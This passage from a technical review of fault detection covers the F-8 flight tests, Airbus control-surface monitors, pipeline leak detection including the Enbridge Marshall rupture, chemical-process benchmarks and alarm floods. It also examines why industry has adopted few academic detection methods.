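Evaluating such detectors is also difficult. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the errors of learned models typically rise late in a run, especially near its end or during contact with a surface, so a detector can appear to detect an anomaly that had no effect. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score with scores from healthy runs at the same time step.

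A detector may not need a dynamics model. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the mean over a run and a measure of similarity to the training data. On standard tests, it was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong competing detectors and needed about 1/600 of the computation. But these two statistics cannot show which equation has failed, and they may miss a fault that the controller compensates for.

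*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a safety certificate directly. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that supports a safety guarantee if its expected change from each state meets a certain condition. The monitor accumulates evidence against this condition from the measured states and raises an alarm when the evidence crosses a boundary. If the condition holds, the probability of a false alarm during a run stays below a chosen level, however long the run lasts. A CUSUM gives no such guarantee, because it will eventually raise a false alarm if the machine stays healthy.

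This monitor tolerates model errors that don't violate the certificate's condition. If the motor's coefficient is 0.89 instead of 0.9 but the condition still holds, the limit on false alarms still applies, whereas a sensitive residual would reveal the error. An alarm from the monitor is therefore more directly relevant to safety than one from a residual, but it does not identify the faulty equation.

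## Fault detection in aircraft flight control

Between 1979 and 1981, NASA tested a model-based fault detector in flight on an F-8 fighter with digital fly-by-wire controls. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers use the pilot's commands and sensor readings to determine how to move the control surfaces, so a faulty sensor can disturb the flight almost at once. The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory developed the detector, and *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis for the F-8 Digital* (Deckert, 1983) describes it and its 13 test flights.

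### Two sensors and a physical relation

The Draper engineers wanted to identify a faulty sensor using only two of each kind, whereas majority voting needs three. Deckert, Desai and colleagues described an earlier version of the detector in *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW* (1978). They point out that a third sensor costs money to buy and maintain but adds little while nothing is broken. Instead, they used physical relations between the suspect pair and the aircraft's other instruments to identify the faulty one.

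The detector that flew monitored 12 signals from ten pairs of instruments. For each signal, the engineers chose a failure size larger than the errors of a healthy sensor, such as 5 degrees per second for the roll rate gyros, which measure how fast the aircraft rolls. Every 0.06 seconds, the detector averaged the latest differences between the two sensors' readings and reported a fault if the average exceeded three quarters of the failure size. With suitable averaging windows, the detector would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm at a difference of half the failure size, and the same chance of missing a full-size fault.

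The sign of the difference between the two sensor readings halves the number of possible explanations. If sensor 1 reads higher than sensor 2, then either sensor 1 reads too high or sensor 2 reads too low. The detector tests both explanations against the other instruments. For a roll rate gyro, for example, it adds up the measured roll rate over time and compares the result with the change in measured roll angle.

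These tests start only when the two sensors disagree, so the physical relations need to be accurate only for the few seconds between detection and isolation. Until the detector outputs a decision, the flight computer can average the two sensors' readings, which halves the effect of the fault.

### Subtracting the worst-case error

Wald's sequential test would be a natural way to decide between the two explanations, but it assumes a healthy sensor's residual averages zero. On the F-8, misaligned gyros, wind and inaccurate aerodynamic data all caused slowly varying residuals in healthy sensors. Over many samples, these residuals would accumulate in the ordinary test as evidence of a fault.

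The detector therefore used a modified test. Apart from a change of sign, its evidence against a sensor grows as

Λ(k) = Λ(k−1) + (m/σ²) [r(k) − E(k) − m/2]

where r is the residual, with its sign chosen so that the suspected fault makes it positive, m is the expected effect of the fault, and σ² is the noise variance. The new term, E, is the largest residual that model errors and permitted sensor errors could produce at that moment. The detector recalculates it at every step, so it grows during maneuvers. Without E, this is Wald's test.

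Suppose the healthy motor runs at u = 3 and its true coefficient is 0.88 instead of 0.9, so its innovations average 1.5 standard deviations from zero. In an ordinary test for a shift of two standard deviations, the evidence for a fault would rise by 1 unit per sample, and the test would wrongly report a fault after about nine samples. With E set to 1.5 standard deviations, the evidence falls by 2 units per sample.

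The subtraction also delays the isolation of real faults. If the coefficient is correct and the actuator loses a third of its effect, the evidence grows by 1 per sample instead of 4, so the test takes about nine samples instead of three. Normally, the test will never confirm a loss below 28%.

The F-8 detector declared a sensor "conditionally failed" as soon as Λ rose above zero, so that a controller could stop using the sensor while the test continued. It declared the sensor "unconditionally failed" when Λ passed 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. The detector could not declare one sensor failed merely because the other seemed to be working. If there still wasn't enough evidence after a time limit (8 seconds for the rate gyros and 60 for the longitudinal accelerometers), the detector ended the test and went back to comparing the two sensors.

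### Results in flight

The detector ran alongside the aircraft's standard fault software without influencing the controls. Pilots used a cockpit panel to add simulated faults to the detector's input readings. The table gives average isolation times for constant offsets of one and a half times the failure size, in nearly steady flight at Mach 0.6 and an altitude of 6,100 meters.

| Sensor | Added offset | What the detector compares it with | Isolation time |
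|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 g | Side force from stored aerodynamic data | 0.30 s |
| Roll rate gyro | 7.5° per second | Change in measured roll angle | 0.48 s |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 3° | Measured acceleration, through stored lift and drag data | 0.54 s |
| Pitch rate gyro | 3° per second | Change in measured attitude | 0.90 s |
| Normal accelerometer | 0.3 g | Change in velocity through the air | 6.51 s |
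| Longitudinal accelerometer | 0.3 g | Change in velocity through the air | 7.26 s |

The last two tests are slow because of the wind. A gust changes the aircraft's airspeed in a way the accelerometers do not measure, so E must allow for it. In 7.26 seconds, an offset of 0.3 g adds up to an apparent speed change of about 21 meters per second. Deckert considered the allowance for wind very conservative and suggested reducing it in calm air.

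The first flights revealed unexpected sensor errors. The altimeters lagged by about half a second and had a hysteresis of 10 to 30 meters, so their readings depended partly on whether the aircraft had been climbing or descending. The engineers had expected the altimeters' main error to be the 3.4-meter steps in their output. They increased E to cover the lag and hysteresis, which made the altitude relation a weaker check on the accelerometers than the other relations. The attitude gyros were too inaccurate at steep bank angles, and NASA replaced them after ten flights.

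One pitch rate gyro also read about 5% low. In a 3 g turn, this error gave both normal accelerometers a steadily growing residual that opposed the effect of an added fault. The detector still identified the faulty accelerometer, but it took 16 seconds.

Some faults were detectable only during maneuvers. When a simulated fault halved the output of a pitch rate gyro, the detector registered a disagreement between the two gyros as the nose moved down, but the motion ended before it could identify the faulty one. The two readings then agreed again near zero, so the detector reset. In the next pitching maneuver, it detected the fault again and isolated it about a second later.

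To test robustness to model error, the engineers gave the detector aerodynamic coefficients that were 10% too low. With the wrong side-force coefficient, it isolated a faulty lateral accelerometer in about half a second. With the wrong lift coefficient, it isolated a faulty angle-of-attack vane in 0.6 seconds during a 3.4 g turn. In both trials, the model error shifted the healthy sensor's residual in the direction of the suspected fault, but by less than E. At high angles of attack, where the stored lift data were less accurate, the detector sometimes could not determine which vane was faulty. It never identified the healthy vane as faulty in the trials with a 10% lift error.

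In the lift trial, both vanes' residuals shifted in the same direction, which suggests a wrong model or another shared cause. A controller certified for a particular lift coefficient would need an alarm for such a shift, but the detector had none.

Two real failures also occurred. The first was a break in the electrical circuit of an angle-of-attack vane at Mach 1.05. The detector identified the faulty vane 24 seconds before the standard software detected the fault, and the standard software could not have identified which of the two vanes was wrong. A spike in the faulty reading delayed the decision by moving the reading outside the range in which the engineers trusted their lift data, which raised E for one sample and set the evidence back. The engineers later widened the range. In the second failure, one of the aircraft's three computers broke down, and all the sensors it read appeared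 to jump to their negative limits. The detector rejected all of them within 1.3 seconds.

### A bias shared by both Mach meters

In the last three flights, the detector isolated the simulated faults well, except that it had difficulty with a positive offset in a normal accelerometer during tight turns. After a long analysis, the engineers concluded that both Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound, were reading 0.05 too low. The meters shared pressure openings, so a single cause could affect both. When the engineers removed the assumed bias from the recorded data and reran the detector, it isolated the accelerometer faults without difficulty.

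An error in the Mach reading changes the expected acceleration, because acceleration in a turn depends on the aircraft's speed multiplied by its pitch rate. At a pitch rate of 5 degrees per second, a Mach error of 0.05 changes the expected acceleration by roughly 0.14 g, nearly half the size of a 0.3 g fault.

The detector could not find this bias directly. The Mach meters agreed with each other, so their difference never triggered a test. A test would have missed the bias anyway, because it compares changes in speed with measured acceleration, and a constant offset cancels out of those changes, like the carriage's position offset. The bias showed up only as poor isolation of faults in another instrument. The 1978 version also started its physical tests at regular intervals to look for faults that affected both sensors of a pair.

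Deckert concluded that the hardest design problem was deciding whether a slow component in a residual came from a fault or from a known kind of error, and that this mattered considerably more than using an optimal decision rule. This is an engineer's judgment, since the project did not compare several decision rules in flight, but the results for the altimeters, the pitch rate gyro and the Mach meters all support it. In each case, an unpredicted slow error limited the detector, and a better statistical test would not have removed that error.

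The whole program included only about nine hours of flight, which Deckert considered too little to measure the rates of false alarms and missed detections. Nine hours without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, only that false alarms occur less than about once every three hours. Deckert also called the analysis of the flight data painstaking and warned that repeating it for each aircraft in a fleet would be impractical.

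### Counting oscillations on the A380

Airbus uses a model-based monitor in regular service for a narrower problem, detecting control surfaces that oscillate because of a faulty electronic component or a broken mechanical part. These oscillations load the structure, so designers must make the airframe strong enough to withstand any that are too small for the monitor to detect. *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* (Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret, 2016) explains that detecting smaller oscillations therefore saves weight.

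The A380's monitor predicts the position of each control surface from the command, using a model of the hydraulic actuator:

speed = V √[(P − F/S) / P₀]

Here V is the speed the actuator would reach without load, which depends on the gap between the commanded and present positions. P is the hydraulic pressure, F the force opposing the movement, S the piston area and P₀ a reference pressure. The residual is the measured position minus the predicted one.

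The monitor filters the residual into frequency bands and, in each band, counts how often it crosses a positive and a negative threshold in turn. Three full oscillations give six crossings. The count falls after a while so that isolated crossings do not add up to an alarm. The time limit for detection is set in oscillations, so a limit of three gives the monitor 3 seconds to detect an oscillation at 1 Hz but only 0.6 seconds at 5 Hz.

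Counting gives the monitor an advantage over the F-8 detector, because a slow model error does not make the residual alternate between the two thresholds. Airbus could use this rule because it knew the shape of the fault in advance. The rule would miss a constant offset or a gradual loss of strength.

Model errors that change quickly remain a problem. To save computing time, the A380 monitor uses fixed typical values for the pressure and damping and assumes that the air exerts no force on the surface. Suppose the air's force offsets a fifth of the pressure. The actuator is then about 11% slower than the model for the same gap between command and position. At a speed that requires a gap of 2 degrees in the model, the real actuator requires 2.24 degrees, so the residual is 0.24 degrees. The error disappears when the surface stops.

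In a recording from a healthy A380 elevator, the residual often exceeded 0.3 degrees and once reached about 1 degree during the first 300 seconds, while the commands changed rapidly. Later, during gentler movements, it stayed around 0.2 degrees. A threshold of 0.3 degrees would have caused many false alarms, so the hard maneuvers limited how small an oscillation the monitor could detect throughout the flight.

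A false alarm also does some harm, because the computer switches off the suspect actuator and moves the surface with the standby actuator, leaving the surface without a backup. Airbus checked the monitor on simulators and during several hundred hours of test flights on four A380s.

The monitor treats the command as correct, and other software checks it. An oscillation in the command moves both the real surface and the predicted one, so it largely cancels in the residual. Xue and Yao (2019) argue more broadly in *Oscillatory Failure Detection for Flight Control System Using Voting and Comparing Monitors* that monitors based on analytical redundancy cannot cover every source of oscillation.

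### How rare errors must be

*From theory to flight tests* (Goupil, Dayre and Brot, 2014) gives Airbus's requirements. The probability that a fault occurs and the monitor misses it must be below one in a billion per flight hour. If a fault occurs once in 10 million flight hours, for example, the monitor may miss at most one in 100 occurrences. False alarms must be rarer than failures of the flight control computer, so that the monitor doesn't make the aircraft less reliable.

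Both requirements must hold throughout the flight. An aircraft may cruise for hours while its control surfaces hardly move, and if a pilot restarts a flight control computer in the air, the monitor must settle quickly afterwards.

Engineers first use flight recordings and simulations to set the threshold high enough to meet the false-alarm requirement. They then determine the smallest fault that the monitor can detect. If the structure cannot withstand a fault that large, they have to adjust the threshold again or find a better residual.

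For safety reasons, Airbus does not create these faults on test flights. Engineers instead add them to recorded data or to simulations in which the aircraft can react. The flights therefore provide evidence about false alarms, but most evidence about missed faults depends on the accuracy of the simulations.

### The A350 filter and the jamming monitor

For the A350, Airbus kept counting crossings but improved the residual. A variant of the extended Kalman filter estimates the actuator's position and some of the model's parameters, so those parameters can change during flight. According to the 2014 paper, this halved the smallest oscillation the monitor could detect while still meeting the requirements for false alarms. *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023) reports that the monitor is certified and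 flying on the A350.

The filter has to avoid adapting to the fault. Engineers tried an early version on the A380 elevator recording, and it reduced the largest healthy residual during the hard maneuvers from about 1 degree to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.25 degrees, the original model gave several false alarms and the filter gave none. But when the engineers added a 5 Hz oscillation of 0.4 degrees to the data, the filter also reduced the residual from that oscillation, and 0.4 degrees was about the smallest it could detect with this threshold. The measured position used to correct the filter already contains the faulty oscillation, while the command may oscillate for legitimate reasons such as turbulence. Goupil and colleagues call the A350 filter tricky to tune for this reason. The A380 model is simpler to set up because it uses only the command.

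A control surface can also jam. Airbus's existing monitor compares redundant signals and applies a threshold to their difference. Working with the University of Bordeaux, Airbus added a small Kalman filter between the comparison and the threshold. This let the engineers halve the threshold, which also halved the smallest deflection at which the monitor could detect a jam. They tested the filter on 15 A380 flights totaling 70 hours, but only for false alarms. Even if there were none, 70 hours would show with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur less than about once every 23 hours. If the flight control computer failed once in 10,000 hours, showing by flight tests alone that false alarms were rarer than these failures would take about 30,000 hours without a false alarm.

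A second method continually estimates parameters that link the command to the surface's position. When the surface jams, one of them moves toward zero because the command no longer has any effect. In tests on simulators and recorded data, the method could detect a jam close to the neutral position provided the command was not zero, because at zero command, a surface jammed there behaves exactly like a healthy one. Gheorghe's doctoral thesis, *Détection robuste et précoce de l'embarquement et du grippage dans le système* (2013), covers both methods and a third that estimates derivatives of the signals. It reports that all three ran in the flight control computer during real flight tests.

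Electric actuators need their own monitors because their mechanical transmission can jam. Boni, Mazzoleni and Previdi designed a jamming monitor from a large set of experiments on a full-scale actuator (*Robust data-driven design of a jamming detection filter for airborne electromechanical actuators*).

### When two of three sensors fail together

Airbus has also studied the weakness of voting that contributed to the Perpignan accident. The 2014 paper describes a method that adds two airspeed estimates, computed from other measurements, to the readings of the three airspeed sensors. Each sensor receives a weight of 1 if its reading is close to an estimate and 0 if it is far away, and the weight falls gradually between two thresholds. The computer combines these weights to decide which sensors to use.

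In an example based on flight data, two of the three airspeed readings became wrong at the same time. Majority voting would have chosen a wrong value, but the new method settled on the remaining good sensor after a brief disturbance and resumed using the other two once they recovered. The method assumes that the sensors and the estimates fail in different ways. An error in the model used to produce an estimate could cause the method to err, as the Mach meters caused the F-8 detector to err.

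### Monitors with guaranteed limits

Engineers are still looking for monitors that detect smaller oscillations. Goupil and colleagues tried measuring the similarity between the command and the surface's position, which requires no actuator model. In early results, the method improved on the existing monitors at most frequencies but was less sensitive to slow oscillations. The aircraft's controller reacts to these with commands at the same frequency, so the command and the position become similar again.

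Keijzer and colleagues instead designed an observer with hard limits on model error, similar in purpose to the set-based observers described earlier. It calculates upper and lower limits on its estimation error from the permitted ranges of pressure, damping, air loads and sensor noise. In a healthy actuator the lower limit can never exceed the upper one, so the monitor raises an alarm if it does.

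In simulations, the A380's counting method could detect oscillations above 3 Hz only if they were two to three times as large as those the new monitor could detect. At lower frequencies, the two methods were comparable. The new monitor raised no false alarms in 96,000 simulations. Its proof rules these out when actuators stay within the assumed ranges, as every simulated actuator did.

Keijzer and colleagues also ran the monitor on 109 minutes of recordings from healthy Airbus test flights, again without a false alarm. The gap between the two limits was usually about 0.6 millimeters of actuator movement, but it shrank to 0.07 millimeters in one flight. As on the A380, rapid maneuvers used up most of the margin. The researchers recommend more extensive tests, including in extreme conditions, before industrial use.

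## Fault detection in pipelines and process plants

When an Airbus monitor finds a faulty actuator, the flight computer switches to a standby. In pipelines and chemical plants, alarms usually go to human operators, who decide whether to stop the equipment and lose production.

Plants are also harder to model than aircraft. Aircraft of one type share a design, but each plant is different, and its reaction rates depend on impurities and aging catalysts that nobody measures continuously. Operators often change the product or the flow rate, which moves the plant away from the conditions where engineers fitted the model. Temperatures and compositions may take hours to settle, so a model error can last for hours, and averaging over a few minutes does not remove it.

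A plant may have hundreds of control loops. If 500 detectors each raise one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the operators receive one every two hours on average.

### Leak detection as a mass balance

The usual residual for a pipeline is a mass balance over a period T:

R = (inflow during T) − (outflow during T) − (increase in the line's contents during T)

R is close to zero when there is no leak and grows with T when there is one. Flow meters supply the first two terms, but no instrument measures the contents of a whole line, which vary with pressure and temperature. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues explain in *Leak Detection Study* (2012) that the simplest systems ignore or approximate the term for the line's contents, so their threshold must depend on T.

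Suppose a pipeline holds 55 million gallons and carries 500,000 gallons an hour. The meters may be off by 0.2% of the flow, and the estimated change in the pipeline's contents may be off by 0.1% of the total volume, or 55,000 gallons.

| Balancing period | Smallest leak above the threshold, as a share of flow | Oil lost by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.2% | 56,000 gallons |
| 1 day | 0.66% | 79,000 gallons |
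| 1 week | 0.27% | 223,000 gallons |

Operators can run several periods at once, so that short ones catch ruptures and long ones catch smaller leaks. But a constant meter error does not average out. A leak of 0.2% of the flow could release 24,000 gallons a day without crossing a threshold.

A real-time transient model reduces the uncertainty about how much fluid the line contains. It solves the equations of fluid motion to calculate pressure, flow and temperature along the line. Engineers either compare these predictions with measurements or use them to calculate the line's contents for the mass balance. The model helps most during start-ups and other changes, when a simple balance is least accurate. Shaw and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated model is very unreliable, and report that most gas companies avoid real-time transient models because gas is so compressible.

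Some systems apply Wald's sequential test to the imbalance. According to Shaw and colleagues, engineers rarely choose the test's error probabilities in advance. Instead, they run the system for two or three weeks, assume there is no leak, and adjust the test until it raises no alarms. Any leak already present would then be treated as part of the normal imbalance.

German rules require two leak detection systems that run continuously and use different physical principles, so that one wrong model cannot disable both. American operators very rarely install more than one system.

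### How many leaks the systems caught

In a study for the US regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), Shaw and colleagues examined companies' reports of 197 releases of oil and other hazardous liquids along pipeline routes between January 2010 and July 2012. Leak detection software was working during 86 of these releases and identified 17 (20%). The general control system, which collects readings and operates pumps and valves, was working during 152 and identified 43 (28%).

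In a tally presented by PHMSA (2012), the software and the control system together were first to identify only 23 of the 197 releases (12%), while members of the public were first to identify 45. The 23 is hard to reconcile with the 43, and some company reports were incomplete, so the percentages are rough. By either count, people or other methods found most of the releases.

Many of these leaks were probably too small for the software to detect, since companies must report releases of as little as 5 gallons. Among 132 leaks and ruptures in the pipe itself, the average release was 29,230 gallons, about half of what the example line loses before a one-hour balance reaches its threshold. But size does not explain every case. Shaw and colleagues found that procedures may have allowed operators to ignore alarms or restart pumps in several of the larger releases, the largest of which was near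 Marshall, Michigan.

### The Marshall oil spill

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, a pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured during the last minute of a planned shutdown. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs the next 17 hours.

Enbridge's leak detection software used a real-time transient model and compared volumes over 5 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours. Within five minutes of the rupture, it raised a 5-minute alarm, the kind that indicates the largest leaks. An analyst attributed the alarm to column separation, a gap in the liquid that forms when the pressure falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapor. The alarm then cleared, as such alarms did whenever the flow stopped, and this reassured the operators.

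At 4:04 a.m., the next shift restarted the line. New leak alarms appeared within minutes, and the analyst again blamed column separation. The operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but after almost an hour the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The staff stopped pumping, discussed the problem and tried again at 7:20 for about half an hour. A supervisor had already approved a third attempt when a gas company worker phoned at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek. The two restarts had spilled about 683,000 gallons, 81% of the total.

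The analysts had a technical reason to distrust the software. Its model assumed a pipe full of liquid, and Enbridge's own procedure described it as unreliable during column separation. But a rupture also drains oil from the pipe and leaves a gap, so the software could correctly report column separation that the rupture had caused. The leak had created a condition in which the staff no longer trusted the leak detector. The learned engine monitor's check for unfamiliar conditions can hide faults in the same way.

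Experience also made a harmless cause seem more likely than a rupture. Analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, and one estimated that three in five concerned column separation. Even the low end of that range is more than 1,100 calls a year, so with one rupture a year, over 99.9% of the calls would have had another cause. But these averages covered Enbridge's whole network. On the ruptured line, staff had attributed only three alarms to column separation in the previous year, none near Marshall. The ground there is also fairly flat, whereas column separation usually occurs at high points.

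The restart could have shown whether the pipe had ruptured or only had a gap in the oil. If it was a gap, pumping would fill it and the pressure would rise. A shift leader estimated that this would take about 20 minutes. The pressure stayed near zero for much longer, which contradicted the gap explanation, yet the staff kept it and repeated the test. The test was also unsafe if the pipe had ruptured, because pumping would release more oil.

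Enbridge already had rules for this situation. In 1991, its staff mistook another rupture for column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then told operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within 10 minutes. Operators also had to treat a difference of more than 10% between the volumes pumped and received as a confirmed leak. At Marshall, the shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe. The NTSB concluded that the control center had come to accept breaches of the 10-minute limit.

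The staff, including a regional manager, also doubted that there was a rupture because nobody had phoned Enbridge about one. Residents, however, had been reporting the smell to the emergency services since the previous evening.

Staff can dismiss almost any alarm if "the model is unreliable here" counts as an explanation. To accept that explanation safely, they need a time limit, a safe action to take when it expires, and a prediction that would fail if there were a real fault. If a controller's safety proof uses the same model and the model is unreliable in the machine's present condition, the proof may not apply in that condition.

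### Statistical monitoring and the Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Chemical plants record large amounts of data, but accurate models of them can be expensive to build, so researchers have concentrated on methods that learn normal behavior from the data. The classic method is principal component analysis (PCA), the conventional detector that was often faster than the set-based observers in the reactor simulations.

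PCA finds the directions in which healthy readings vary most. Let x be a vector of readings, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The columns of P are the main directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each. The detector computes two statistics:

t = Pᵀ x

T² = tᵀ Λ⁻¹ t

Q = ‖x − P t‖²

T² is large when the plant is far from its usual operating point. Q is large when the readings no longer fit their usual relations, so it works like a parity relation learned from data.

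Suppose a motor's command and speed have a correlation of 0.98, and P contains only the direction in which both rise together. If the command is half a standard deviation above its mean and the speed half a standard deviation below, neither reading is unusual on its own, but Q is 0.5, 25 times its healthy average. If both readings are four standard deviations above their means, Q is zero and T² is about 16. The cause may be a fault or an operator choosing a higher speed.

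Researchers usually test these methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant simulation from the Eastman Chemical Company. According to *SensorSCAN* (2022), it has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which turn four gases into two liquid products. The data contain 41 measurements and 11 control variables. The 20 standard faults include sticking valves, sudden changes in the feed, increased random variation and a slow drift in the reaction rates. The plant is unstable without control, so researchers simulate it with its controllers running.

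Those controllers can hide faults. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes "controllable" faults, for which the control system compensates so well that the process state hardly changes.

Three faults are especially hard to detect: a step in the temperature of one feed (fault 3), random variation in the same temperature (fault 9), and a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water (fault 15). *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) follows a common practice of leaving them out, on the grounds that they cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. Dynamic PCA, which adds earlier readings to each data vector, does not help much to detect them, according to *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020).

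Leaving out the three hard faults raises the average scores. *Explainability* (2021) omits them and reports that PCA detects an average of 62% of faulty samples with T² and 75% with Q, while a deep network reaches a test accuracy of 96%. A method that detects 75% of samples for the other 17 faults and almost none for these three averages only about 64% over all 20.

*Fault diagnosis*, documentation for the ICE software library, includes the three faults in a comparison of detection methods, although its rows appear to be numbered one too low. With the numbering corrected, PCA and four neural-network methods detect between 0.1% and 39% of the samples with these faults. A sixth method, a recurrent network that processes readings in sequence, detects 94% to 100%, with a reported false-alarm rate of zero.

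If that result holds up, the three faults affect the order of the readings rather than their mean or variance. However, the result comes from a single simulator, where the training and test runs share the same equations and types of fault. The engine competition at Linköping showed how much worse a learned detector can perform when healthy operation changes.

### Alarm floods

A single fault can also set off more alarms than operators can interpret. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The UK Health and Safety Executive's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, their displays gave no overview of the process, and the large number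 of alarms made their response less effective.

The operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Meanwhile, liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet was closed. A mass balance around the vessel would have shown that more liquid was entering than leaving, regardless of what the valve's indicator read.

One of the lessons listed by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) is to limit alarms to a number that an operator can effectively monitor. Under the current standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, an average of about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood, and the rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that threshold.

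These limits restrict how sensitive each detector can be. If one operator is responsible for 500 detectors and engineers reserve a tenth of the acceptable alarm rate for false alarms, the operator can receive at most about 14 false alarms a day, so each detector can raise one only about every five weeks. Higher thresholds do little to prevent an alarm flood, because a serious fault pushes many connected variables far beyond their limits. Fault signatures could help by grouping the alarms that one fault would explain.

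Operators can distrust alarms even when they are rare. The acceptable average of one alarm every 10 minutes amounts to 72 in a 12-hour shift. Enbridge's analysts received at most 4.2 calls per shift on average, but they dismissed the alarms at Marshall because nearly all earlier ones had turned out to be harmless.

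## Why industry adopted little of the theory

Few of the methods described so far have entered service. Zolghadri, a control researcher at the University of Bordeaux, counted about 4,000 papers on fault detection and diagnosis across all engineering fields in one decade. Yet aircraft and spacecraft in service made very little use of modern methods. One exception was the A380's oscillation monitor.

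Adoption changed little over the following years. *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems* (Zolghadri, 2017) found few real applications beyond the Kalman filters that combine measurements from navigation sensors. *A review of fault management issues in aircraft systems* (Zolghadri, 2024) still described a "noticeable disparity" between academic methods and the needs of the aviation industry. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024) reported that majority voting was still widely used for air data sensors.

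Neither 2024 review covers 2025 or 2026. But the A350's oscillation monitor took about eight years to go from first idea to certification, so the fault detection methods used on airliners are unlikely to have changed suddenly in those two years.

### Simple checks already met the requirements

A runaway is a fault in which a control surface moves without a command and may continue to its mechanical stop. Airbus detects it with one line of arithmetic:

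ε = i − K (u − y)

Here, i is the measured current in the actuator's valve, u the commanded position, y the measured position and K a fixed gain. The computer raises an alarm if ε stays above a threshold for a set time. Zolghadri wrote that this check covers the fault well enough and gives no false alarms, so a more advanced method would have to offer something extra.

Many early papers presented model-based methods as a replacement for heavy, expensive duplicate hardware. Zolghadri considers this argument misleading for aircraft and sees the methods as a supplement to that hardware. Software can identify a broken actuator, but the aircraft still needs another one to move the control surface.

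The existing checks are weaker when a common cause makes several sensors fail together. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on ADDSAFE, a European research project, manufacturers have shown for certification that two simultaneous wrong readings of a flight parameter are extremely improbable. Under the Airbus requirements described earlier, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion flight hours. Yet two angle-of-attack sensors froze together on a flight near Perpignan in 2008 and on another near Bilbao in 2014, and the A320 family had flown far fewer than a billion hours by then. Lopes and colleagues list lightning, damage to the aircraft's nose and forgotten sensor covers as other common causes. The simple checks satisfied the regulators, but better ones were still needed.

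### Fourteen designs and one Airbus benchmark

The ADDSAFE project ran from 2009 to 2012 and tested whether academic methods could meet industrial requirements. Airbus supplied a detailed simulation of a twin-engine airliner that included the control laws, actuators, sensors and wind. The faults included stuck ailerons, oscillating surfaces, elevators that jammed or ran away, and one or two faulty sensors. Airliners already had monitors for these faults, so the aim was to detect smaller faults earlier.

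The research teams produced 14 designs. Deimos Space, the Spanish company that led the project, tested each in simulation on 1,200 healthy flights and 1,000 with faults. Thirteen designs gave no false alarms, and the worst missed-detection rate was 0.3%. Ten detected every fault well within the time limit. CORDIS reports that nine designs earned full marks on all three measures.

Airbus took five designs to its test benches. It had planned to take only two, because one test campaign can occupy up to 20 engineers. At least four designs with full marks were left out, so detection performance alone did not determine the selection. According to CORDIS, Airbus chose the five for their potential and light computing load. Three designs needed 14% to 22% of the flight computer's capacity, which the assessors considered unrealistic. Five others needed 3% to 7%, which was acceptable, and the remaining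 five needed at most 2%. These figures cover 13 designs, the same total that Marcos, Peñín and Caramagno give in *Model-Based FDIR*.

Designs that did well in simulation at first lacked robustness on the benches, where real flight computers ran the code, and some missed faults in certain configurations. The teams corrected these problems over several campaigns, the last funded by Airbus itself. One difficulty was the computers' limited numerical precision. Rounding the coefficients of a filter with more than two states could make its output diverge, so engineers had to split such filters into chains of smaller ones.

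The simulations also could not show whether the false-alarm requirement was met. Even if each healthy run had represented a full hour of flight, the total would be 1,200 hours, far short of the roughly 30,000 estimated earlier for the jamming monitor. Airbus sets such a strict requirement because an airline loses money whenever a false alarm grounds a healthy aircraft.

ADDSAFE ended with a bench demonstration and included no flight tests. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on RECONFIGURE, the project that followed, again concludes that the designs needed more bench tests and then flight tests.

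### Code, computing time and tuning

Flight control software must meet the strictest assurance level for onboard software. Airbus engineers assemble it from a small set of graphical blocks, such as adders, filters and look-up tables, and a tool turns the diagram into code. Goupil and colleagues point out that a matrix calculation that takes one block in ordinary design software becomes a long series of multiplications and additions here. Multiplying a 5 × 4 matrix by a vector takes 20 multiplications and 15 additions.

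They also rule out online optimization. This excludes the exact set-based test described earlier, which solves a linear program at every step.

In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice in LPV fault detection* (2014), Vanek, Edelmayer and colleagues compare two of their own ADDSAFE designs. A model of the actuator was enough for the elevator, which has three independent measurements, but the aileron has only one, so its monitor had to infer the fault from the motion of the whole aircraft.

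| | Elevator monitor | Aileron monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What the model covers | One actuator | The whole aircraft |
| False alarms and missed detections in 2,200 runs | None | None |
| Tuning parameters | About 10 | About 20 |
| Code blocks | 75 | 2,159 |
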